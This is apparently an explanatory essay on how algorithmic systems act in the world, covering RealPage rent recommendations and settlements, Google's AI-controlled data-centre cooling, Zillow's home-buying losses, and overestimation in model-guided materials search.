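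Performative power counts a $50 fall in rent the same as a $50 rise, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the firm's objective. The swap test compares two particular objectives and records whether rents rise or fall. A firm with great performative power might never use it, and then swapping its objective for a similar one would change very little.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, where a firm predicts as well as it can from existing data, from steering, where it chooses an algorithm partly because of how people will respond to it. They prove that a firm with little performative power gains little extra from steering. In their theoretical model, a monopoly can have a lot of this power, while two firms with interchangeable services may have none, because users can leave either one for the other.

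*An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment that measured this power in web search. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results, as a change to the search engine's algorithm might. Because the extension chose at random, the difference in clicks showed the effect of the arrangement. Results that it moved down lost a substantial share of their clicks, even though the linked pages were the same. The volunteers could have scrolled down to any result, much as a manager could reject a recommended rent.

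No one has published an experiment of this kind on rents, but a rough calculation is possible:

average change in rent = share of apartments with the software × compliance rate × change in recommended rent

Suppose RealPage raised every recommendation by $50, and landlords passed on the full amount whenever they complied and none of it otherwise. About 10.4% of American rental homes in metropolitan areas used its software. With a compliance rate of 45%, the middle of the range in the complaint, the average rent would rise by

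0.104 × 0.45 × $50 ≈ $2.30 a month.

With a compliance rate of 85%, it would rise by about $4.40. The increase would be much larger in places where most landlords use such software. In Irvine, California, 72 of the 78 buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data used it in 2019. If all 72 used RealPage's software and had the same 45% compliance rate, the average rise there would be about $21. The often-quoted 80% is RealPage's estimated share of the market for this kind of software, and using it in the formula as a share of apartments would exaggerate the national effect nearly eightfold.

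These are illustrations, not estimates of RealPage's actual power. Managers would probably refuse more often if the recommendations suddenly became too high, and landlords without the software might raise their own rents in response. Multiplying Calder-Wang and Kim's $24.9 by the compliance rate would also be a mistake, because they estimated that figure from the rents landlords actually charged, which already reflect every refusal.

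### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the Justice Department filed their proposed settlement on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage may no longer use other landlords' private data when it calculates rents, but it may still train its models on such data once the data are at least 12 months old. According to the Justice Department, the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also stop its market surveys and accept a court-appointed monitor.

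Landlords can keep auto-accept, but they must set its limits themselves, according to the law firm Reed Smith. RealPage may not require them to accept a recommendation. The settlement also changes the software's guardrails, which limit what it can recommend. Previously, recommendations could exceed the market maximum but could not fall below the market minimum. Landlords must now be able to let recommendations fall below the minimum by as much as they can exceed the maximum. The program also may not lower its target for new leases to justify a higher rent.

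A landlord can therefore still choose wide limits and leave nearly every rent to the software. The settlement changes the data behind a recommendation more than it limits the authority a landlord can give the software. Rents should fall if competitors' current data caused the increase, but part of the increase could continue if the cause was software that underestimates how many tenants a building would lose. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

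North Carolina's case against RealPage was still active after the approval, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the country, had already agreed to pay several states $7 million and to stop using RealPage to set rents. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports further settlements with the District of Columbia.

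In a separate case in Tennessee, renters sued RealPage and dozens of landlords. On 15 October 2026 the court approved settlements worth $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The landlords deny wrongdoing. The court dismissed the lawsuit only for the defendants that had settled, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled. According to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish article that draws on Bloomberg, these defendants were 41 property companies, and the renters' case against RealPage continues.

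## Google's data-centre cooling: from advice to direct control

Rent recommendations arrive once a day, so a building manager has time to consider each one. In a data centre, the most energy-efficient way to run the cooling equipment changes from hour to hour with the weather and the heat from the servers. Google first had its operators carry out an AI system's recommendations for this equipment, and two years later it let a system change the settings directly. Both systems were meant to reduce the energy used for cooling.

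A typical large cooling plant pumps chilled water through the building to pick up heat. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Operators or software choose the *setpoints*, target values for quantities such as water temperature, and simpler controllers keep the equipment at those values. The choices affect one another. For example, running a cooling tower harder takes more electricity but reduces the amount the chillers use.

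### Advice that operators carried out

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the advice system, which Google built with its sister company DeepMind, an AI laboratory. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. The networks predicted the data centre's future *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE:

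PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.12 means that cooling, electrical losses and everything else use 12 units of energy for every 100 the computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the building within its operating limits.

In a test at one live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the overhead in the PUE by 15%. Suppose the computers draw 100 megawatts (MW) and the overhead is 12 MW, including 4.5 MW for cooling. Cutting the cooling by 40% saves 1.8 MW, which is 15% of the overhead and 1.6% of the building's total consumption of 112 MW.

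Evans and Gao show a typical day of testing. The PUE dropped when they turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Comparing the same building within a day rules out many other explanations, but they don't say how many days they tested or how they allowed for weather and server load. They promised a fuller publication. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), the 40% claim later drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

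The operators learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment rather than less. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Peter Pellerzi, a Google engineer, similarly says in Google's podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that nobody could sit at a control panel and adjust the knobs every two minutes. Neither of the two DeepMind articles gives the share of recommendations that operators carried out, so it is unclear how much of the possible saving was lost because of their workload.

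### The five-minute cycle

Under direct control, software in Google's cloud receives a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discards any of the billions of possible actions to which it assigns low confidence or that would break the operators' safety rules. It then sends the actions with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

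If the software breaks a safety constraint, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. The advice system relied on operators to make changes, but the new system changes settings itself, within limits that people set, unless an operator or a safety check stops it.

Some of the software's settings surprised the operators. In winter it used the cold weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Pellerzi describes it turning down the chillers and speeding up fans and pumps based on the forecast for two hours ahead.

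Gamble and Gao report a 12% improvement over the plant's performance before AI control when direct control began, and about 30% nine months later. They attribute the increase to more data, as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. But they describe no comparison group that would separate the effect of more data from that of other changes at the plant over the same months.

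### Why 40% and 30% are not comparable

These figures don't show that advice works better than direct control, because they were measured differently. The 40% comes from comparing one data centre with the recommendations switched on and off. The 30% is an average for a system that Google used in several data centres, measured against their past performance. Gamble and Gao don't say whether operators were already following AI advice during the baseline period. If they were, the 30% would come on top of an earlier saving. For example, a plant that cut its cooling energy from 100 units to 60 with advice and then saved another 30% would end up at 42.

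The two results also use different measures. Evans and Gao report total cooling energy, while Gamble and Gao report energy per unit of cooling, which can fall even when the servers produce more heat and total cooling energy rises as a result.

Google also gave the direct-control system a narrower operating range than it could have, to prioritise safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduces the possible savings. If the most energy-efficient water temperature lies outside that range, the system can't choose it, however often it checks, whereas an operator might have approved it as a recommendation.

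A fair comparison would keep the plant, the predictions and the permitted range the same. Operators would carry out the recommendations on some days, and the software would act directly on others. Neither article reports such a test.

### Two trials against an existing controller

Stronger evidence that an AI controller can save energy comes from outside Google's data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, report live trials at two sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

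Both plants already had an automatic controller that followed fixed rules. The researchers alternated it daily with their own controller, BCOOLER, for about three months at each site. They discarded data from the first two hours after every switch so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each set of conditions. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, while keeping to the comfort limits about as well as the old controller.

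The researchers had improved the old controllers' settings before the trials, so BCOOLER might save more compared with an average plant's controllers. But the trials took place between the cool and warm seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when it was hot and demand was high, so the figures may overstate its savings in a hot summer.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings and used ten neural networks to predict the results of each. For a combination a, it calculated

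score(a) = μ(a) + σ(a)

where μ is the average predicted energy use and σ measures how much the ten networks disagree. It normally picked the lowest score among the combinations that it expected to satisfy the constraints. If combination A had a predicted use of 500 kW and a disagreement of 40, its score would be 540. Combination B, with a prediction of 510 and a disagreement of 10, would score 520 and win. About 5% of the time, BCOOLER instead favoured promising but uncertain combinations such as A, to find out what they did.

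### Learning from past data alone

Those experiments mattered because the model had learned little from past data about how the settings affected energy use. The old controller always reacted to the same conditions in the same way, and it left many settings unchanged throughout the record. A neural network could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling while ignoring the settings almost entirely, which made its forecasts useless for choosing a setting.

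Luo and colleagues checked for this by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing its predictions with a few dozen relationships they knew from engineering and from the data. When demand is low, for example, running two chillers takes more power than running one. They also cut the number of measurements the model received from 176 to 50, but it still did not learn how the number of pumps affected energy use. They eventually trained it only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

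Direct control thus improved the model as well as carrying out its choices. Advice could also have produced varied data if operators had been willing to try unusual settings, but it would have taken more of their time. There is similar evidence from a separate Google system. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that needed only a few hours of live experimentation to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor more efficiently than the existing controllers. According to University of Waterloo course slides on that work, *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, it also cost less to run than controllers built from data without such experiments.

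### Constraints that people had to write

BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could guarantee that a setpoint stayed within its range, but it could only predict whether the water would stay cold enough, since that also depended on weather and demand.

The facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote contradicted one another and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, so the old controller took over. Others were too strict and forbade actions that BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen, even though the old controller sometimes took them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these rules, which gave the same objective more effect without changing the learning method.

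The number of chillers to run was set by hand-written rules rather than the neural networks. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this choice required looking further ahead than the other settings did. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept any of BCOOLER's settings, and either Trane or the researchers could end AI control if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing.

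### What others have confirmed

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, unless a public primary source shows that Google used it. The software might instead have used predictive control, which forecasts the result of each option and picks the best. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but many of them worked for Google or DeepMind, so this is not independent confirmation. Either method could have controlled the plant, so the uncertainty about the size of Google's savings matters more here. Pellerzi recalls savings of 15 to 40%, but he says he is not an expert on the system, so his figure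 does little to reduce that uncertainty.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Zhan et al., 2025) later reported savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre. The system learned from existing data, so past data can be enough at some plants.

Such deployments are still uncommon in the research literature. Ullah, Begum and Ullah's *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) examined 28 studies of control methods. Of these, 18 tested the methods only in simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production facility. The counts are approximate because the review classified studies from abstracts. It also warns that the studies' savings can't be ranked because their baselines differ too much. The same caution applies to the 14 to 21% and the Trane results.

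### More frequent action in the same plant

9to5Google's *Artificial intelligence is now directly controlling cooling at Google data centers* reports that Google's operators wanted automation because it could make finer adjustments, more often and with fewer mistakes. The value of more frequent adjustments depends on how quickly conditions change. Suppose the best water temperature drifts by a tenth of a degree every five minutes, and the plant wastes 1 kW for each tenth of a degree its setting is off. An operator who corrects the setting once an hour will waste 5.5 kW on average, while software that corrects it every five minutes will waste almost nothing. If the best temperature drifts by only a tenth of a degree an hour, the operator will waste about 0.5 kW. The savings are not proportional to the number of decisions, because each setting stays in force until someone or something changes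 it.

Even with direct control, the software could only adjust the equipment already there. At one of the Trane sites, BCOOLER's twelve settings covered water temperatures, flow and pressure, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use. It could set a chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) and run at most three chillers. In hot weather the equipment ran close to its maximum capacity, which Luo and colleagues suggest is why the savings were smaller. Capacity was then close to being the limiting factor, and better settings could do little about it.

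The swap test gives a similar result. If someone reversed BCOOLER's objective so that it used as much energy as possible, it could run unnecessary pumps and make the water colder than the building needed. This might greatly increase the plant's electricity bill, but the limits on each setting would still apply, and an operator could switch back to the old controller.

Cheaper cooling can still affect the world outside the plant if people respond by buying more computing. Ullah and colleagues propose subtracting the energy for this extra demand from the direct saving. They calculate demand as

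new demand = old demand × (1 + εδ)

where δ is the fractional fall in the cost of computing and ε is how strongly demand responds to it. In the earlier example, advice saved 1.8 MW. If that made computing 0.5% cheaper and ε were 1, demand would grow by 0.5% and use about 0.55 MW, leaving a net saving of about 1.25 MW. Ullah and colleagues did not measure ε, and none of the 28 control studies they examined included this effect.

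## Zillow: from publishing a price estimate to buying homes on it

Zillow, an American property website, used its price models to decide how to spend its money, whereas Google's cooling software could only adjust equipment that Google already owned. In 2018 Zillow began buying homes at prices based on those models, and by the summer of 2021 it was buying more than 100 a day. That November it announced that it would close the home-buying business, and it expected to lose more than $500 million on homes it had bought or agreed to buy.

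### The published estimate

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of what a home would sell for today. It covers more than 100 million American homes. According to *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* (Metz, 2021), the model uses tax and property records, details that owners submit, and photographs. Zillow earned most of its money by selling advertising and customer leads to estate agents, and the Zestimate attracted visitors to its site.

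According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the median Zestimate was as much as 14% off the eventual sale price in the early days. By 2021 the median error was 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for all others. The estimates for listed homes may be more accurate partly because an owner's asking price is a strong clue to the sale price. With a median error of 6.9%, half of the estimates for unlisted $300,000 homes would be off by more than $20,700.

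Such errors did Zillow almost no harm while it only published the estimates, whether they were too high or too low. An owner who relied on a bad estimate might ask too much or too little for her home, but she, not Zillow, would bear the loss. Some homeowners sued over their Zestimates in 2017, but the suit failed.

### From estimate to cash offer

Zillow Offers opened in Phoenix and Las Vegas in April 2018. It made Zillow an *iBuyer*, a company that uses software to make quick cash offers for homes, which it then repairs and resells. Investors who later sued Zillow describe the original process in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022):

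1. An owner who liked her Zestimate asked Zillow for an offer.
2. Pricing specialists adjusted the figure.
3. Computer models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then made an initial offer at the price it expected to resell for.
4. A renovation team inspected the home, and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs to reach a final offer.

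Zillow offered the full price it expected to resell a home for, so it relied on a service fee for its margin. *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022) puts the fee at 5 to 9%.

People checked the early offers closely. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Zillow hired local estate agents to work out their own prices, which it compared with the algorithm's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers. Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, had already set a target of 5,000 homes a month when he reduced both checks so that offers would go out faster and cost less to prepare.

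In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer on certain homes, eventually in more than 20 cities. The investors allege that this removed the pricing specialist from the process. The inspection remained, so the Zestimate was never enough to complete a purchase by itself. But the inspectors were looking for necessary repairs, so they would have had nothing to deduct if the model overvalued a house in perfect condition because it had no data on the noise from a nearby bar.

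### Sellers choose which errors Zillow pays for

Suppose every home in a town is worth $300,000 to both its owner and the buyer. The buyer's model estimates half of them at $285,000 and the other half at $315,000, so its estimates are right on average. The buyer offers each owner the estimated price. Owners know what their homes are worth, so they refuse the low offers and accept the high ones. Out of 100 offers, the buyer gets 50 homes and overpays by $15,000 on every one, or $750,000 in total. In the notation used earlier,

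E[offer − value] = 0, but E[offer − value | owner accepts] = $15,000.

The errors don't cancel out as the buyer purchases more homes, because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Economists call this *adverse selection*. At 5,000 homes a month, the buyer would overpay by $75 million a month. A system that picks the best of many predictions can overestimate in a similar way, but here the sellers choose which offers to accept.

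The example depends on the owners knowing something that the model doesn't. If they had no idea what their homes were worth and accepted offers at random, the errors would cancel out. But an owner can ask an estate agent or collect a rival offer, and she knows whether the basement floods. Mike DelPrete, a property technology strategist, told Metz that an agent looking at a house can spot in one second a critical factor that isn't in any database.

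The buyer can protect itself by offering less, but in this example it still could not make a profit, because no owner would sell for less than $300,000. An iBuyer needs owners who will give up some money for a quick sale. Tomasz Piskorski of Columbia Business School finds that many sellers accept about 3% less on average to avoid the usual process. If every owner in the town would do so, they would all sell for $291,000. The buyer could then change all its offers by the same amount, with these results before fees and costs:

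| Change to every estimate | Offers | Homes bought out of 100 | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower by $24,000 | $261,000 or $291,000 | 50 | $450,000 gain |
| None | $285,000 or $315,000 | 50 | $750,000 loss |
| Raise by $6,000 | $291,000 or $321,000 | 100 | $600,000 loss |

A buyer should lower its offers if it wants profit and raise them if it wants as many homes as possible. With the same model, a buyer pursuing the most homes gets twice as many as one pursuing profit, but loses money.

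*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem in real home sales and modelled a market with adverse selection. The data ran from 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB. It found that iBuyers resold homes quickly and earned a 5% spread. A simple formula based on a home's features explained iBuyers' prices well, which suggests that they relied on algorithms. They also favoured places where homes sell easily and automated valuations have small errors.

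Piskorski, who co-wrote the paper, writes that a valuation error just above 5% is enough to attract owners of problematic or overpriced homes and make iBuyers' market share collapse. That threshold comes from the researchers' model of the market and is below the Zestimate's median error of 6.9% for homes that were not on the market. Zillow told Lambert that most of the homes it bought were not yet listed. The comparison is rough because the two percentages may measure error differently and Zillow's final offers also depended on an inspection.

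GeekWire reports that only 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer ended up selling to it. A low acceptance rate would normally limit the effect of a system's mistakes, and it did keep Zillow from buying far more homes. But because sellers chose whether to accept, the average error across all offers was a poor guide to the error on the homes Zillow bought.

### The purchases of 2021

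House prices rose very quickly in early 2021 and Zillow's forecasts were too low, so its offers were weak and it bought fewer homes than it wanted. Purchases then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters, to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, according to CNN's *Zillow to exit its home buying business, cut 25% of staff* (2021). That autumn, Zillow reportedly sought an average of about $400,000 each for 7,000 of its homes. At that price, the third-quarter purchases would have cost almost $3.9 billion, far more than the small budgets that language models have since managed in vending-machine tests.

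Zillow could buy homes much faster than it could sell them. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, and its inventory rose from 3,142 homes to 9,790. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow hired 2,500 people in the first nine months of the year, but its staff and contractors still could not repair and resell homes fast enough, which made labour the limiting input. Unused wire in the paperclip workshop could wait on a shelf, but an unsold house cost Zillow interest, tax and insurance every day and could lose value.

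The delay also meant that Zillow learned slowly from its mistakes. It had owned the median home it sold in October for 84 days, up from about 50 in March. At the third quarter's pace, it would buy almost 9,000 more homes in that time. It could learn something sooner from how buyers responded to its listings, but still far more slowly than in the five-minute cycle in Google's data centres. Zillow also couldn't undo a purchase the way an operator can reset a water temperature.

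In mid-October Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year, blaming shortages of labour and supplies. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or some 2,000 jobs. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The write-down and expected losses totalled $544 million to $569 million, or about $30,000 for each home it owned or had under contract.

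CNN reports an even worse average gross loss for the third quarter, $80,771 per home sold. That figure appears to spread the whole write-down, including the part for unsold homes, over the 3,032 homes sold. Without the write-down, Zillow would have made an average gross profit of roughly $19,500 on each of those sales.

Lambert follows one house near Cincinnati whose owners asked for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, listed it for $366,000, and sold it three months later for $329,000. The owners received $11,500 more than they asked, and the next buyers paid $21,000 less than Zillow had, so much of what Zillow lost on such homes was a gain for other people. Its purchases may also have pushed up prices for people looking for a home, but Lambert thinks Zillow alone is unlikely to have moved the national market. Americans bought about six million homes that year, so even Zillow's busiest quarter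 made up well under 1% of purchases.

### Bad forecasts or raised offers

Barton blamed forecasting, saying in November that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow's spokesperson told Metz that the Zestimate was only a starting point and that the difficulty lay in predicting prices three to six months ahead. A model that predicts rising prices when they are about to level off will misprice every house at once, whereas one that misses a leaking roof will misprice only that house.

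Zillow had little room for such errors. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, said in September 2021 that the company aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. In the second quarter it had made almost 6%, largely because prices rose while it owned the homes. Its forecasts had therefore already been far off, but the error had been profitable.

The investors blame Zillow's managers. They allege that Zillow had missed its purchasing targets and responded with a programme called Project Ketchup, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's summary in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). From about late May or early June until August, managers allegedly added an average of 4 to 8% to offers, above what the algorithm and the pricing analysts advised. A later court order, in the appendix to Zillow Group's (2026) Supreme Court petition, describes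 increases of up to 7%. Zillow also allegedly cut the amount of work it ordered on each home and the rates it paid until contractors began refusing jobs, which would have made its labour shortage worse.

These allegations rely partly on former employees, and the judge had to assume the allegations were true when he decided whether the case could proceed. Other evidence gives them some support. A person familiar with the decision told Bloomberg Businessweek that Zillow "turned up the dials" in the second quarter. Redfin, a competitor, had started making more cautious offers in March. On appeal, Zillow argued that it had not revealed its manual increases until after it closed the business. This implies that it made them, but not that they were as large as the investors claim.

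Kahn (2021) reports in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* that Zillow expected to lose 5 to 7% on the homes it owned or had agreed to buy. The alleged increases of 4 to 8% could account for most of that loss. However, the model had been underestimating prices, so part of the increase may only have brought Zillow's offers up to what homes were worth at the time.

The differences between cities are harder to explain by a uniform increase in offers. Bank of America examined more than 300 homes Zillow had for sale and found that Zillow would lose about 2% on average at the current asking prices. In Austin, Kahn reports, Zillow was asking 7% less than it had paid. Local forecasting errors would produce these differences, although managers could also have raised offers more in some cities than others. A sample of unsold homes probably exaggerates the average loss,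 because the best purchases tend to sell first.

Most of these accounts came from people with a stake in them. Zillow's executives had reason to blame an unpredictable market, and the investors' lawyers had reason to blame the executives. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who said the code was not at fault, included competitors who sold the same service. The evidence best fits a combination of causes in which the model's forecasts were too low, managers raised offers to catch up with their targets, and price growth then slowed before Zillow could resell the homes.

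A trial might have established how much each contributed, though the case was about what Zillow had told its investors and could have ended without a finding on what caused the losses. Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) gave the trial date as September 2027. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, and later that month Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle, according to Corso's *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit* (2026). KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that Zillow's lawyers had denied fraud and called Zillow Offers a business decision that did not work out.

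### Whose objective the money served

Zillow built the Zestimate to predict sale prices accurately and paid a $1 million prize for improvements to it. Neither explanation suggests that the software had an objective of buying homes. People at Zillow set that objective and provided the money.

If bad forecasts caused most of the losses, Zillow was trying to earn a small, steady margin on each home and lost money by acting on the model's errors. A more accurate model would then have prevented much of the damage. If the raised offers caused most of the losses, managers were trying to buy a large number of homes, as in the last row of the table, and overrode the model to do it. A more accurate model would then have helped only if they had followed it. Google's operators could override their software to stop it, whereas Zillow's managers allegedly used overrides to spend more than the model recommended.

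Growth and profit were related objectives, however. Barton told shareholders that Zillow Offers could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, and told employees that it would have to be at least ten times its current size. Managers who overpaid for homes in the summer of 2021 may have seen the losses as necessary to reach that scale. An owner deciding whether to accept an offer had the same reason to take an extra $15,000 whether it came from a forecasting error or from a manager rushing to grow the business.

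## GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory: predicted results against measured ones

Zillow bought too many overvalued homes because sellers accepted the offers that were too high. A computer search can run into the same problem when it compares predictions for many designs and keeps the highest, because it tends to pick a design whose prediction is too high. Measuring the design would reveal the error, but in chemistry that takes ingredients, equipment and labour. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which robots carried out experiments designed by the language model GPT-5.

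### Why the best prediction is usually too high

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 candidate recipes and a model that predicts how good each one is. The true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors are independent of the true values and follow the same distribution, so the model is right on average.

Each prediction is a true value plus an error, which gives the predictions a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning recipe therefore has a predicted value of about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Its expected true value is

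E[true value | prediction] = prediction × s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors. Both are 1 here, so the winner is really worth about 2.3, half of what the model predicted.

The search still helped, since a recipe picked at random would have an average value of 0. But the best of the 1,000 recipes has a value of about 3.24, and the model usually ranks some other recipe above it. Searching a million recipes raises the predicted value of the model's top pick to 6.9 and its true value to 3.4, so the result improves but the overestimate grows too. If the model's errors were twice as large, a search of 1,000 recipes would raise the top pick's predicted value to about 7.2 but lower its true value to 1.4.

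Halving every prediction would remove the overestimate in the first example, but the same recipe would still have the highest prediction. Testing can change which recipe the chemist chooses. If the chemist accurately measures the ten recipes with the highest predictions and keeps the best, that recipe will be worth about 3 on average.

### Searching with a fixed set of data

*Offline model-based optimisation* is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem when no new measurements are possible during the search. Engineers fit a model to a fixed list of past designs and their measured results, then look for the design with the best predicted result. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the main difficulty is that the data may contain few designs from the region where the best ones lie. The search then moves into that region, where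 the model is unreliable.

When some predictions have larger errors than others, choosing the design with the highest prediction can mean choosing a worse one. Suppose one design resembles past ones and has a predicted value of 2.5, with a typical error of 0.5. Another is unlike anything in the data and has a predicted value of 4, with a typical error of 2. By the formula above, the familiar design is worth 2.0 on average and the unfamiliar one only 0.8. Comparing the corrected values would lead to the right choice, but calculating them requires knowing how large the errors are where there are hardly any data.

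*Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Fu and Levine, 2021) estimates this uncertainty by supposing different results for a candidate design and refitting the model to each one. If the model can fit many different results equally well, the data provide little information about that design.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) instead trains the model to give lower predictions for the designs that a search would reach. Training minimises a quantity of roughly this form:

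prediction error on the data + α × (average prediction for designs the search reaches − average prediction for past designs)

where α sets how cautious the model should be. BCOOLER, the cooling controller, used a simpler form of caution when it added its networks' disagreement to the predicted energy use. Other methods covered in the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) give more weight to past designs from promising regions or add expert knowledge to the model.

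*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) argues that these methods often identify unfamiliar designs through one particular model or search procedure, so they may miss others. The methods also lower the score of an unfamiliar design that happens to be excellent, and nobody would know it was excellent without testing it.

### GNoME: crystals that exist in a calculation

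In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how neural networks first estimated the energies of more than a billion candidates. The researchers then calculated the energies of the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics, and retrained the networks on the results. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures that the networks selected as stable were also stable according to DFT, up from less than 6% at the start.

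A crystal counts as stable here if rearranging its atoms into competing crystals would not lower their energy. Most of the 2.2 million were stable compared with previously known crystals but not compared with other new ones, which left 381,000 stable crystals.

All the feedback in this procedure comes from a computer. Retraining brings the networks' predictions closer to DFT's results, but it can't correct DFT's own errors about real crystals, so the 80% measures how well one calculation predicts another.

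Some of the predictions matched real crystals. Merchant and colleagues found 736 that other researchers had made independently, and *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists 17 recently made structures. The 736 are about 0.2% of the 381,000, but chemists have never tried to make most of the others, so this percentage is not a success rate.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the database of stable structures and matched each to a known type of crystal structure. They also found 18,138 entries containing radioactive elements such as actinium, which are very rare in nature. Ten is a small sample, and a new compound with a familiar structure may still be useful. However, they also identified an error that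 affects much of the database.

In many real crystals, two similar metals share the same positions at random, which chemists call *disorder*. DFT calculations of this kind assume a temperature of absolute zero and put one element in each position, so they arrange the metals in a regular pattern, but at the temperatures used to make crystals, the metals usually mix. The Materials Project, a public database that supplied GNoME's starting data, contains only ordered structures, so the ordered version of a known mixed crystal can look new. A search for crystals missing from the database therefore favours these false discoveries, and because the errors all make known crystals look new, a larger search doesn't average them out.

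### The A-Lab: when the measurement is in dispute

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, was built to make predicted crystals with robots. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which shows how atoms are arranged from the way a sample scatters X-rays. Software analyzed the measurements, and if less than half of a product was the intended crystal, an algorithm proposed another recipe.

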